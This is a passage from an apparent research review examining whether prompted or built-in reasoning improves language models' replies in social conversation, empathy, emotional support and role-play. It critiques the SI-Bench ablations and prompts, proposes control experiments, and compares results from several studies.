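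The baselines are also unreliable. GPT-4o's CoT replies average 5.07 over the 312 conversations but only 4.32 in the ablation, with the same five points in the prompt. That difference of 0.75 is larger than four of the five ablation effects for GPT-4o. Qwen-2.5-Max's ablation baseline is instead higher than its main average (5.23 against 4.85), and every one of its ablated scores is compared with that baseline. A baseline that was high by chance would make every point in the prompt look useful, as Huang and colleagues report for this model.

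It is also not very surprising that all four models scored lower without one of the five steps. If removing a step had no effect and each score were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all four falling would be 1 in 16 for a given step and about 28% for at least one of the five.

Doubao-1.5-Pro's rise is one of the larger effects and may have a simple explanation. In the main results, where the model appears as Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character, its traces average only 2.63 for both motivation and cause. Grades were 0, 5 or 10, so at least 47% of them must have been 0, and for motivation a 0 means that the model misread the other person. If a model often gets someone's motives wrong, it's no surprise that its replies improve when it stops writing about them. But this doesn't explain why bad replies also follow good analyses.

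Huang and colleagues ran the ablation on the four models with the largest differences between CoT and direct scores, in either direction. This is an odd choice for explaining a loss, because CoT had raised the mean scores of GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-Max. For those two models, the ablation can suggest which steps help, but there was no drop in mean score to explain. The ablation also uses only mean scores, while the clearest evidence against CoT is in the win rates.

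### Two prompts with different instructions

The trace is only one of the differences between a CoT reply and a direct reply in SI-Bench. The two prompts, which Huang and colleagues print in full, also contain different instructions:

| | CoT prompt | Direct prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Expert who handles difficult social situations with various techniques | Same |
| Goal | Influence the conversation and build a deep connection | Same |
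| Analysis | Five points to fill in | None |
| Examples of social aims | Yes, such as comforting, showing interest or setting a boundary | None |
| Menu of techniques | 24 techniques in six groups | None |
| Match between plan and reply | The reply must be consistent with the chosen technique | None |
| Style | Natural and colloquial | No instruction |
| Length of reply | At most 15 characters | At most 15 characters |

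SI-Bench tests models in Chinese, and the Chinese prompt lists changing the topic as a technique for controlling boundaries, next to tactful refusal. It also lists "find a new topic" as a way to keep a conversation going and "switch topic" as a possible aim. The English translation leaves out both techniques and keeps only "transition" among the aims, so its readers could easily miss how much the prompt influenced the model's choice.

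The prompt's consistency rule, which requires the reply to match part of the trace, makes things worse. If the model chooses "shift the topic" from the menu, its reply must visibly do so. A tactful speaker might notice that the plan sounds cold and soften or drop it, but the model would be breaking an instruction if it did that. Its over-literal application of the plan may therefore be partly obedience. The rule also makes the similarity result less surprising.

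The reply rubric gives 0 to a reply that makes the conversation stagnate by evading or diverting the topic. The trace rubric gives 10 to an advanced or combined strategy that suits the speaker's intention, and the trace in the phone call got full marks. A model can therefore score 10 for planning to change the subject and 0 for doing so. Some of the apparent gap between thought and action comes from this difference between the rubrics.

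One difference between the conditions, the instruction to write naturally, should help the CoT replies, because the rubric gives 0 to stiff or robotic language. They still lost most comparisons. The instruction may have had little effect, or the CoT replies might have done worse without it. The 15-character limit applies to both conditions, but it may be harder for a model to meet when it also has to display a technique, because one short sentence leaves little room to soften a change of subject.

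The human expert's replies also got worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the format rather than to a lack of thought. In their view, the prompt forces a person to follow explicit steps designed for language models, and this interferes with the more intuitive way people handle social situations. The format could also interfere with the models, since a chat model has learned to write messages from a great many examples, few of which came after a form with five fields. If so, the lower win rates would reflect this particular form, and a looser instruction to think about the other person first might do less harm. The form's formal style could also carry over into the reply, an effect called style drift.

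### Was the direct condition free of reasoning?

To show that reasoning makes replies worse, an experiment needs a condition without reasoning. SI-Bench may not have had one for the models with built-in reasoning. According to Google, the smallest thinking budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 128 tokens, enough for a few thoughts about one chat message. It is less clear which ByteDance model was tested, because Huang and colleagues call it both Doubao-1.6-Thinking and Doubao-Seed-1.6. Besides the thinking version, ByteDance Seed describes a variant that can decide for each prompt whether to think. In its adaptive mode, this variant reasoned on 37% of the questions in MMLU and 70% in the harder MMLU-Pro. If SI-Bench used that variant, it may have reasoned before only some of its direct replies.

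Hidden reasoning is also a problem in the CoT condition, because a model could use it to choose a reply before filling in the form, then write five points that fit that reply. The visible trace would then closely resemble the reply without having caused it.

Turning off a model's built-in reasoning doesn't always stop it from reasoning in its visible text. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and looked for reasoning in the visible text before the answer. A judge model counted a response as reasoning only if it contained a step of inference, so "Let me think about this" didn't count. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions.

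An explicit instruction to answer without any reasoning cut the overall rate of visible reasoning from 45.57% to 5.39% on multiple-choice questions, and from 99.69% to 62.00% on open-ended ones. It also lowered accuracy on the open-ended questions by about 15 points. To check that the difference between formats wasn't just because some questions were harder, Lei and colleagues rewrote the same maths questions in different formats for one model, Qwen3-32B. It reasoned visibly in 36.90% of cases when it only had to check a proposed answer, and in 90.14% when it had to produce the answer itself.

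Lei and colleagues' open-ended questions were maths problems, which usually need intermediate steps, so their rates can't be applied to chat. SI-Bench's single short reply field also leaves little room for visible reasoning. A model could still reason without showing it, but Lei and colleagues' method can't detect this because it covers only visible text. Their result is more relevant to experiments that switch thinking off and don't limit reply length.

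### Experiments that would separate the causes

The instructions, the content of the trace, or the mere presence of extra text before the reply could each make replies worse. SI-Bench changes all three at once, so separating their effects would require a condition that isolates each one.

One could test the instructions by keeping the whole CoT prompt, including the menu, but having the model write its reply before the five points. Wei and colleagues did the same with arithmetic when they put the reasoning after the answer. In a model without hidden reasoning, the five points can't affect a reply that comes before them, so any remaining loss must come from the prompt.

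The reverse test keeps the trace and drops the instructions. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They took traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, and placed the first part of each trace in a prompt without the hint. Then they sampled 100 continuations to measure how much the transplanted text alone changed the answer. The equivalent in SI-Bench would be to place a finished five-point analysis after the direct prompt, without the menu or the consistency rule, and ask for the reply. Sampling many replies for each trace would also show whether a failure like the phone call is typical of that trace or happened by chance in one reply.

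Replacing the reasoning trace with filler of the same length tests whether the presence of extra text alone has an effect. Kaplan (2026) used filler in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to study a different outcome, how often a model declined to seek extra resources or influence for itself. He fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. The model trained on the harmful mix declined 23 percentage points less often when it answered without reasoning, 5 points less often after 256 tokens of its own reasoning, and 15 points less often after 256 tokens of either dots or one repeated sentence.

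Meaningless text may have had almost half the effect of real reasoning. This result is tentative, because the comparison between filler and no reasoning was clear in only one of four cases and Kaplan added it after seeing the data. But it's a good reason not to assume that a trace's content causes whatever follows it.

Kaplan first used a passage of reasoning about a trip to Kyoto as filler, and most of the answers were then about the trip. Irrelevant text in the reasoning block can therefore carry over into an answer. The filler in a chat experiment has to be free of content, or it will itself make the replies worse.

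If only one of the three causes were at work, these conditions would give different patterns:

| | Instructions at fault | Content of the trace at fault | Presence of extra text at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT prompt, reply first | Worse than direct | As good as direct | As good as direct |
| Direct prompt with the trace added | As good as direct | Worse than direct | Worse than direct |
| Direct prompt with filler added | As good as direct | As good as direct | Worse than direct |

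Real results would probably be a mixture, but the sizes of the losses would show how much each cause contributes.

Another useful control is to give a model a trace it didn't write. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had weaker models answer maths, knowledge and logic problems using traces from stronger models. With complete traces, the weaker models came within 0.17 percentage points of the stronger ones' accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, and within 3.63 points on logic puzzles. In a chat experiment, several models could write replies from the same highly rated trace. If all of them did worse than when they replied directly, the trace would probably be the cause. If only some did, the difficulty would lie more in turning a plan into a message. The human expert could also write some replies from Gemini-2.5-Pro's analyses.

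Giving the model a trace from a different conversation would test whether the analysis needs to be relevant. In mathematics, a trace can help even when its reasoning is invalid. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on traces with 30% of the sentences shuffled, so that the reasoning was never valid. On problems with 15 operations, these models still got 75% right, against 25% for models with no trace. The researchers argue that one can't tell what a trace does by reading it, and has to change it and see what happens to the answer. Nobody has done this yet with the traces in SI-Bench, and the cause suggested for the phone call example was inferred from reading.

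Cheng and colleagues also cut each trace into ten pieces and had the weaker models answer after one piece, then two, and so on. On AIME, when the models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the answer had appeared in the trace. The same procedure could separate over-literal application from loss of relational context. The five-point analysis can be cut after each point, and the strategy comes last. If replies stay good through the first four points and get worse at the fifth, over-literal application is the better explanation. If they start getting worse while the model is still analysing the other person's motives and feelings, the strategy can't be the cause, because the model hasn't named it yet.

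## Prompted reasoning in empathy, emotional support and role-play

SI-Bench covers one reasoning prompt and one kind of conversation. Since 2023, other researchers have tried different prompts, mostly for replying to people in distress or speaking as a fictional character. Some of these prompts improved the replies. Comparing them with the prompts that made replies worse gives further clues to the cause.

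### Early experiments on empathy

*Investigating the Effects of Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought on Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested the prompt "Let's think step by step" on about 1,500 conversations from EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset in which people talk about emotional situations. As in Kojima and colleagues' procedure, the model first wrote out its reasoning, then wrote the reply after the words "Therefore, the response is". Step-by-step prompting did no better than ordinary prompting on most automatic scores, particularly those for empathy.

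One of the empathy scores, exploration, measures how much a reply asks about the other person's feelings and experiences. CoT raised this score but moved it further from that of the human reply to the same message. If someone writes that their dog died last week, a friend might say, "Oh no. How old was he?" A reply that asks how they are coping, what they miss most and whether they feel guilty explores more, but it's a lot to answer. Lee and colleagues infer that the reasoning makes models write too much about the other person's emotional situation.

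Huang and colleagues cite this study for a stronger claim, that step-by-step reasoning can make a model focus too much on the literal analysis of emotions and weaken its grasp of the context. The exploration result supports only part of that claim. A model's replies may dwell on feelings more than human replies do because it analyzes emotions too literally or loses the relational context, but also because it asks too many questions.

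Lee and colleagues had more success with a sentence about perspective-taking, "Let's put [speaker] in [interlocutor]'s shoes", with the two people's names filled in. It beat "Let's think step by step" by about 21% on emotion accuracy and about 7% on intent accuracy, and it also beat ordinary prompting. The procedure seems to have been otherwise the same. If so, the model still wrote something before its reply, and the improvement came from the content of that text.

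Generic reasoning can also make a model worse at recognising feelings. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), models had to predict the emotion words that people used when writing about themselves. When told to think step by step, some small models strayed from the task and didn't answer with an emotion word. Larger models gave valid answers as often as before but performed worse overall. Stiff prose can't explain this drop, because the task asked only for emotion words.

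Some models did well at analysing emotions in SI-Bench, but a written analysis can mention several feelings, whereas predicting an emotion requires choosing the right word. *Fluent but Unfeeling* also found that the best models overused words such as "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated", while people more often wrote "tired", "sad" or "scared".

### Reasoning built around conversational cues

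Two other studies from 2023 had better results with steps designed for dialogue. In *Cue-CoT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had models look for signs of the user's personality, emotions and psychological state before replying. They tested five models on six Chinese and English datasets of questions from users with needs they hadn't stated outright. On all six datasets, the replies were more helpful and acceptable than those from standard prompting.

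The other study, *Dialogue Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Commonsense-aware Conversational Agents* (2023), trained a separate model, DOCTOR, to write the reasoning for a dialogue system. The training examples came from large language models, which the researchers considered unreliable, so they kept only examples with consistent and helpful reasoning. Dialogue systems that received DOCTOR's reasoning wrote significantly better responses.

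Neither method is much like the one in SI-Bench, though. Cue-CoT has the model look for information about the user rather than pick a technique from a menu. DOCTOR was trained on reasoning that had already passed a test of usefulness, whereas the models in SI-Bench had to use whatever analysis they wrote.

The conversations differed too. Helpfulness is a sensible criterion for grading replies to long questions about personal problems, because the person asking probably wants a thoughtful answer, but it is less suitable for grading replies to flirtatious jokes.

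### Emotional support with a plan or a few tags

Emotional chain-of-thought (ECoT) is closer to the form in SI-Bench. The model first identifies the emotion of the person seeking support, then uses it to choose a strategy and write the response. *Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ECoT with direct replies and with a shorter method it introduces, in which the model writes a tag such as "Question", "Humor" or "Reflection of feelings", then the sentence it describes. The model may then add another tag and sentence.

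They measured word overlap with human replies on several datasets, including DailyDialog, which contains everyday conversations, and ESConv, in which people discuss problems such as stress at work with a supporter. Four interns also rated replies from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

| | Direct | ECoT | Concept tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, DailyDialog, Llama-3 8B | 3.35 | 1.78 | 3.62 |
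| Word overlap, ESConv, Llama-3 8B | 3.47 | 3.16 | 4.75 |
| Word overlap, ESConv, GPT-4o | 3.48 | 3.64 | 4.62 |
| Human satisfaction, Llama-3 8B | 2.60 | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| Human satisfaction, Llama-3 70B | 3.00 | 3.03 | 3.41 |
| Human satisfaction, GPT-4o | 3.50 | 3.53 | 3.82 |

On DailyDialog, ECoT almost halves word overlap for Llama-3 8B. Yet the interns rated ECoT replies slightly higher than direct ones for all three models, and they liked the replies with concept tags best.

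### Why word overlap and human ratings disagree

The overlap measure is BLEU-2, which compares a model's reply with one human reply:

BLEU-2 = BP × √(p₁ × p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the model's reply that also appear in the human reply, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and BP is a penalty for model replies shorter than the human reply. Suppose someone is nervous about an exam and the human reply is "You will be fine tomorrow." The reply "You will be great tomorrow" shares four of its five words and two of its four pairs, so its score is √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63, or 63 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. "Want me to come with you?" shares one word and no pairs, so it scores 0, though many people would find it kinder.

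The scores in the table are all below 5, so the replies shared very little wording with the human ones under any method. A fall from 3.35 to 1.78 means a small overlap became smaller. Stiffer writing could cause this, but so could longer replies, since extra words usually lower p₁ and p₂. The human replies in DailyDialog average only about 14 words.

CIDEr, another automatic overlap measure, gives more weight to distinctive phrases. For the same model and dataset, it moved in the opposite direction, rising from 1.99 with direct replies to 2.43 with ECoT.

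BLEU-2 is also a good measure of quality only if the human reply is a good target. The interns gave the original human replies an average satisfaction score of 3.30, lower than that of every GPT-4o method, so a reply that differs more from the human one is not necessarily worse.

Much of the apparent conflict between the interns' ratings and the overlap scores disappears when both are compared on the same kind of conversation. The interns rated replies from ESConv and EmpatheticDialogues, but the steep fall in overlap occurred on DailyDialog. On ESConv, ECoT lowered overlap only slightly for Llama-3 8B and raised it for GPT-4o. Nobody knows whether the interns would have liked ECoT's replies to everyday chat.

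### How much weight the human ratings can bear

Gu and colleagues don't say how many replies the interns rated, but judging by the averages, there were probably only about 9 to 12 for each method and model. The four scores that make up satisfaction for GPT-4o's direct replies are 3.67, 3.56, 3.56 and 3.22, which are all multiples of 1/9 after rounding. The same scores for Llama-3 8B with ECoT fit multiples of 1/12, and other rows fit multiples of 1/10 or 1/11.

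With ten replies for each of two methods and a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the 95% margin on the difference between their averages would be

1.96 × 0.7 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.61

The largest gain over direct replies in the table is 0.48. The concept tags did better in all three models, which is mildly encouraging, but ECoT's gains of 0.03 for the two larger models are too small to be meaningful.

The definition of satisfaction is also a problem. The satisfaction score is the average of four scores: whether a reply avoids provoking resistance, whether it soothes the person, whether it shows an accurate understanding of their state, and whether it matches the predicted strategy. ECoT and concept tags make a model state its strategy, so there is an obvious strategy to compare the reply with. It is unclear what strategy a direct reply was supposed to match.

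Leaving out the score for matching the strategy changes the result for ECoT:

| Average of the other three scores | Direct | ECoT | Concept tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 2.57 | 2.83 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3 70B | 2.97 | 2.97 | 3.49 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.80 |

ECoT now helps only the smallest model. The tags still come out ahead everywhere. (GPT-4o's published satisfaction score of 3.82 with tags is probably a slip, because its four parts average 3.78.)

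Gu and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare Llama-3 8B's tagged replies with the original human replies in ESConv, and it preferred the tagged ones in 71.71% of cases. But they told GPT-4o to put adherence to the strategy first and treat naturalness as one of the secondary points, so this result doesn't establish whether the replies sounded natural.

The published examples of tagged replies are mixed. When a user mentioned that a first attempt at pizza had been "a bit of a fail" but tasted okay, the model wrote "It sounds like you were a bit disappointed with the first attempt" under the tag "Reflection of feelings". Under "Humor", it joked that even a failed pizza is still pizza. The joke sounds much more like something a friend would say than the reflection does.

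In another example, a user wanted somewhere to stay on the west side of town. The model chose the tag "Affirmation and Reassurance" and congratulated the user on "a good head start on planning your trip to Cambridge" before discussing hotels. The three-word tag seems to have led the model to apply it too literally.

### Seventeen models in character

Role-play depends on manner even more than emotional support does, because the model has to sound like a particular character. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) compared direct and CoT prompting in 17 models on six benchmarks.

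The researchers open with an example in which someone tells Captain Jack Sparrow, the film pirate, that his boat has been stolen. GPT-4-Turbo's direct reply begins "Not stolen, mate—temporarily misplaced" and ends with "savvy?", Sparrow's catchphrase. With CoT, the model says that his ship has gone off on an adventure without him and that "I'll just steal her back". The researchers think the direct reply fits the character better. It does have more of his verbal habits, but stealing back his own ship is a good joke for a pirate, and some readers might prefer the CoT reply.

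Feng and colleagues found that CoT was more likely to lower performance on four of the benchmarks and raised it on the other two. The table gives the number of models that did worse with CoT, based on the published scores with the parts of each benchmark weighted equally:

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Models worse with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR | Identify a character's motive | Multiple choice | 16 of 17 |
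| SocialBench | Questions about characters, and memory of conversations | Mostly multiple choice | 11 of 17 |
| HPD | Reply as Harry Potter | Word overlap | 10 of 17 |
| CharacterEval | Reply as one of 77 Chinese-speaking characters | Another model's ratings | 10 of 17 |
| InCharacter | Answer personality questionnaires in character | A model interprets the answers | 4 of 17 |
| RoleBench | Answer general and role-specific questions in character | Word overlap | 1 of 17 |

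The clearest loss is on CroSS-MR, where average accuracy falls by almost ten percentage points, but models don't write dialogue in that benchmark. The clearest gain is on RoleBench, where models write responses. The total of four losses and two gains is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning makes the wording of replies worse.

HPD and RoleBench don't settle the question either, since both measure overlap with a reference text and have the same weaknesses as BLEU-2. CharacterEval is the most relevant of the six because it rates the replies themselves. Its scores, most of which lie between 2 and 3, change by an average of only about −0.01 across the 17 models. No human raters compared the two kinds of reply.

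### Attention diversion and style drift

To explain the losses, Feng and colleagues read 50 cases from each benchmark in which one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did worse with CoT. They describe two causes. One is attention diversion, in which the model loses some focus on its role because it has to reason at the same time. The other is style drift, because reasoning tends to be structured, logical and formal, while a character's speech should be vivid and expressive.

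Like the phone call in SI-Bench, these examples are all failures, and the researchers don't count how often formal replies occur with or without CoT. The model is also small, so GPT-4-Turbo may behave differently.

The detailed CharacterEval scores are a better test of style drift. They cover 12 qualities, including how humanlike a reply is, how accurately it reflects the character's knowledge, and how much of that knowledge it uses. If reasoning makes replies stiffer without making them less correct, humanlikeness should fall while accuracy stays about the same.

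With chain-of-thought prompting, humanlikeness scores fell in 12 of the 17 models, and scores for displaying knowledge rose in 11. Accuracy fell in eight, rose in eight and didn't change in one. GPT-4-Turbo's humanlikeness fell from 2.78 to 2.51 while its score for displaying knowledge rose from 1.91 to 2.26, which would fit a character whose replies had become more like lectures.

These ratings may be unreliable, though. The highest humanlikeness score, 3.69, went to Qwen2.5-1.5B with CoT, well ahead of a model in the same family almost 50 times larger. It seems more likely that the rating model misjudged the smaller model's replies than that they were really so lifelike.

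Style drift can't explain losses on multiple-choice questions, where the wording of the answer doesn't count. Attention diversion could, but if it were the main problem, it should harm most questions about the character. In the model that Feng and colleagues inspected, Qwen2.5-7B, the effect depended on the type of question. On the English part of SocialBench, CoT lowered accuracy on questions about a character's behaviour and style from 80.27% to 63.38%, but raised it on questions about the character's knowledge from 79.62% to 89.47%. The reasoning may have helped the model work out facts but made it worse at judging how someone would act.

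Some of the losses may come from how the models formatted their answers. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the same English knowledge questions fell from 83.13% to 46.05% when it reasoned first. A few sentences of reasoning about a character are unlikely to make a capable model so much worse at recalling what the character knows. The model may have reasoned without then giving its choice in the format the scoring program expected, much as the small models in *Fluent but Unfeeling* stopped giving emotion words.

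However, *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that suitable CoT prompting makes a model more consistent in its role. Feng and colleagues also think the remedy may be a different kind of reasoning, in which a model playing a historical figure, for example, reasons with the knowledge and biases of that person's era. Role-Aware Reasoning, a training method discussed later, takes a similar approach.

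### People can like a formula

In emotional support, raters often don't seem to think formal or formulaic replies are worse, although the idea of style drift depends on that assumption. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three models wrote some of the replies, and people with a background in psychology wrote the rest. Other people gave the models' replies average empathy ratings between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies.

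The researchers then labelled the phrases in each reply with ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling, giving advice and asking a question. They looked for a sequence of tactics that would fit as many of the models' replies as possible. In its shortest form, the template is

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

X is an expression of the writer's own feelings, P is paraphrasing, V is validation, E is encouragement, A is advice and I is information. A question mark means the tactic is optional, and a plus sign means one or more tactics from the brackets in any order. Longer versions add more rounds of reassurance and advice.

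The stiff reply about the cancelled dinner fits this template. "I understand that you feel guilty" paraphrases the other person's feelings, "I value our connection" expresses the writer's own, and "Let's find an alternative date" offers a solution, so the sequence is P, X, A. The reply "Only of your boss. Thursday?" doesn't fit because it opens with a joke.

The full template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. Gueorguieva and colleagues had developed it on those same replies, so they also tested it on a new sample with newer models and 1,000 posts. There it matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the human ones. The human replies in the new sample were popular Reddit comments, and 68% of them mentioned the writer's own experience, which the template leaves out.

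The study shows that replies can be rated highly even when few people would write that way, but it doesn't compare reasoning prompts, so it can't show that CoT makes replies more formulaic. ECoT's order of emotion, strategy and response could easily push a model towards this template without lowering its scores for emotional support. SI-Bench's annotators, who gave a 0 to anything stiff or robotic, would have marked the same habits down.

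A single rating also can't measure the effect of repetition, which none of the ratings above cover. A reply that paraphrases, validates and advises may seem attentive the first time, but someone who gets the same sequence after every bad day will probably notice.

### What separates the prompts that help from those that hurt

The methods with the most useful contrasts are these:

| Prompt | What the model does before it replies | Result |
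|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | Reasons freely | No better than ordinary prompting |
| Perspective-taking sentence | Considers the other person's position | Better emotion and intent accuracy |
| Cue-CoT | Looks for signs of personality, emotion and psychological state | More helpful and acceptable replies |
| ECoT | Names an emotion and picks a strategy | About the same satisfaction |
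| Concept tags | Writes a short label before each sentence | Slightly higher satisfaction in a very small sample |
| SI-Bench | Fills in five points and picks a technique that the reply must match | Annotators usually preferred direct replies |

Length may partly explain the differences in results. The tags are the shortest form of reasoning here and did better than ECoT with all three models. *Leveraging Chain of Thought towards Empathetic Spoken Dialogue without Corresponding Question-Answering Data* (2025) found that a model that replies to speech tended to produce more repetitive or meaningless words when given longer CoT prompts. A prompt with worked examples scored 1.79 for content, against 3.37 for one without examples, though it scored higher for empathy (3.43 against 3.14). But one of the two sentences that Lee and colleagues compared worked much better than the other, although they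 are about equally short.

That comparison is the best evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. The spoken-dialogue study also supports this, since its best results came from steps the researchers had specified in advance. With a generic prompt, the model sometimes left out important steps. But social content can't be enough by itself, because SI-Bench's form includes motivation, emotion and intention, and its CoT replies still lost most comparisons.

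The difference could instead depend on how much the steps dictate the reply. Perspective-taking and Cue-CoT direct a model's attention but leave the content of the reply open, while SI-Bench's prompt makes the model commit to a technique and then display it. The concept tags don't fit this explanation well, because a tag fixes the purpose of the very next sentence and the interns liked the results. Still, a tag such as "Humor" leaves the joke open, and the model can change direction with another tag a sentence later. When Gu and colleagues had Llama-3 8B generate its own tags, satisfaction was 2.90, between the 2.60 for direct replies and the 3.08 for tags from a list, though with so few replies that ordering could be chance.

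The kind of conversation is an equally plausible explanation. Most of the gains come from conversations with people who want help with a problem, and they may welcome a reply that spells out their feelings and offers a plan. SI-Bench's users were teasing, testing and rejecting each other, often in situations where it is a mistake to spell things out. A prompt that helps a model comfort a stranger could make it worse at answering a joke, but none of these studies had people rate the same prompt on both tasks.

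## Switching built-in reasoning on, off or longer

With some models, researchers can run the same conversation twice and change only the setting for built-in reasoning. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing two prompts, because neither run gets extra instructions such as SI-Bench's menu of techniques. It's also better than comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, since two models usually differ in other ways, such as size and training data.

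The two runs use the same weights, but the model's developers may have trained it differently for each mode. If they used friendlier examples for replies without thinking, those replies may be warmer for that reason alone. Conversely, a model that wasn't trained on empty thinking blocks may write worse direct replies than it could have learned to write. Switching thinking off also doesn't guarantee a direct reply, since Lei and colleagues found that some models kept reasoning in their visible text.

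Token limits can also distort the result. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing models in multi-turn conversations, capped most outputs at 1,024 tokens in its main comparison. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.4 scored 75.46 without thinking, while Gemini-3.1-Pro and GLM-5 scored 33.98 and 25.88 with thinking. The two thinking models may have used up their tokens before they finished answering.

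### Thinking length in role-play

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of how thinking length affects written social replies, in *Thinking in Character*. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on role-play examples in which a larger reasoning model had written both the reasoning trace and the reply. They ran the model with its normal reasoning, with none, with a short fixed trace, and with forced long reasoning. To force long reasoning, they replaced the marker that ends the thinking with a phrase such as "wait", so the model had to continue.

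They scored the replies on CharacterBench, which has its own scoring model. It covers 11 qualities but gives 13 scores, because consistent attributes and consistent behaviour get two scores each. These are some of the results:

| | None | Short | Normal | Forced long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic responsiveness | 2.93 | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.53 |
| Emotional self-regulation | 3.05 | 3.02 | 3.05 | 2.62 |
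| Human-likeness | 2.61 | 2.73 | 2.68 | 2.14 |
| Engagement | 2.83 | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.62 |
| Memory consistency | 3.69 | 3.75 | 3.81 | 2.59 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| Knowledge boundaries | 3.31 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.93 |
| Consistent behaviour (mean of two scores) | 3.60 | 3.49 | 3.77 | 2.90 |
| Average of all 13 scores | 3.49 | 3.51 | 3.57 | 3.05 |

Normal reasoning scores slightly higher on average than no reasoning, and almost all of that lead comes from memory, facts, knowledge boundaries and consistent behaviour. Empathetic responsiveness falls by 0.28 with reasoning. For example, if the model is playing a ship's doctor and a user says her brother has drowned, reasoning may make the model more likely to remember which ship he sailed on but less likely to say something kind.

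The loss of warmth is narrow, though. Human-likeness is slightly higher with normal reasoning than with none, and emotional self-regulation is the same, whereas style drift should make replies less humanlike. With 13 scores, one could easily go against the average by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because both settings with little or no reasoning score higher on empathy than both settings with more.

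The short trace gets the best scores for empathy, human-likeness and engagement. This resembles the result for concept tags, where a few words of planning did better than a longer analysis. However, Tang and colleagues' short trace is fixed, so it can't contain reasoning about the particular user. Its small advantage over no trace may come from giving the model a filled thinking block, as it usually has.

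Forced long reasoning sharply lowers the average score, mainly through lower scores for memory and consistency with the character. But its scores for knowledge boundaries and moral stability are the highest of the four. The model's replies seem to have stayed careful while fitting the character less well.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the traces. Forcing the model to continue lowered their coherence from 2.71 to 2.53 and their effectiveness (how well they led to a suitable reply) from 3.84 to 3.64. The traces and the replies got worse together, so this isn't a reasoning-answer gap. The traces' relevance to the character hardly changed (3.54 and 3.56), which is mild evidence against attention diversion. The collapse may have more to do with making a model keep writing after it has learned to stop, so it tells us little about models that reason at length without being forced.

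The switch also measures only the effect of writing a trace, not of having learned from traces. A version of Llama-3 8B fine-tuned on the original role-play dialogues, without reasoning, averaged 3.19 overall and 2.43 on empathy. The distilled model scored higher on both even with its thinking off, so it evidently retains some of what it learned from the larger model's examples when it writes no trace.

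### The same model on multiple-choice questions

Tang and colleagues ran the same four settings on SocialBench, where the model chooses answers to social questions instead of writing replies. Here forced long reasoning came out best:

| | None | Short | Normal | Forced long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding situations | 30.4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 46.4 |
| Detecting emotions | 34.9 | 31.5 | 38.6 | 39.9 |
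| Detecting humour and sarcasm | 75.0 | 76.0 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| Average of all nine scores | 59.2 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 61.5 |

The setting that produced the worst replies was therefore the best at answering questions about social life. A researcher who used only SocialBench would conclude that the model should think for as long as possible, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from CharacterBench alone.

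Questions about humour and sarcasm are an exception, with accuracy falling by 16 points from no reasoning to forced long reasoning. The situations selected for SI-Bench include jokes and irony, so it would be useful to know whether larger models show the same pattern. If a model's reasoning leads it to take a joke literally, its reply will probably be literal too.

### Social judgements in newer models

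Most 2026 comparisons that switch reasoning on and off test a model's judgement. *PerSo*, for example, has the model assess arguments from ChangeMyView but never write a reply. ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and credit replies that change their mind. In one task, the model reads a post and one reply to it, then predicts the poster's belief, emotion and intent by choosing among four descriptions of each. In a separate task, it rates two replies for persuasiveness and gets a point if it gives the higher rating to the one the poster credited.

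These are the accuracies for three sizes of Qwen-3.5, without and then with thinking:

| | 4B | 35B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 66.0 → 63.5 | 71.75 → 69.75 | 80.5 → 79.0 |
| Emotion | 25.25 → 25.0 | 35.75 → 41.25 | 41.0 → 48.75 |
| Intent | 60.75 → 60.5 | 73.75 → 66.5 | 75.0 → 74.5 |
| Picking the persuasive reply | 64.0 → 66.5 | 75.0 → 73.0 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

Belief and intent get worse at every model size, but emotion gets better in the two larger models. *PerSo*'s explanation is that emotions depend on subtle cues that careful reasoning can pick up, while people usually state their beliefs openly, so more thinking only complicates matters.

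Most of these changes are small. Each of the first three rows rests on 400 questions. If thinking changes whether one answer in five is right, the 95% margin on a change is about

1.96 × √(0.2/400) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

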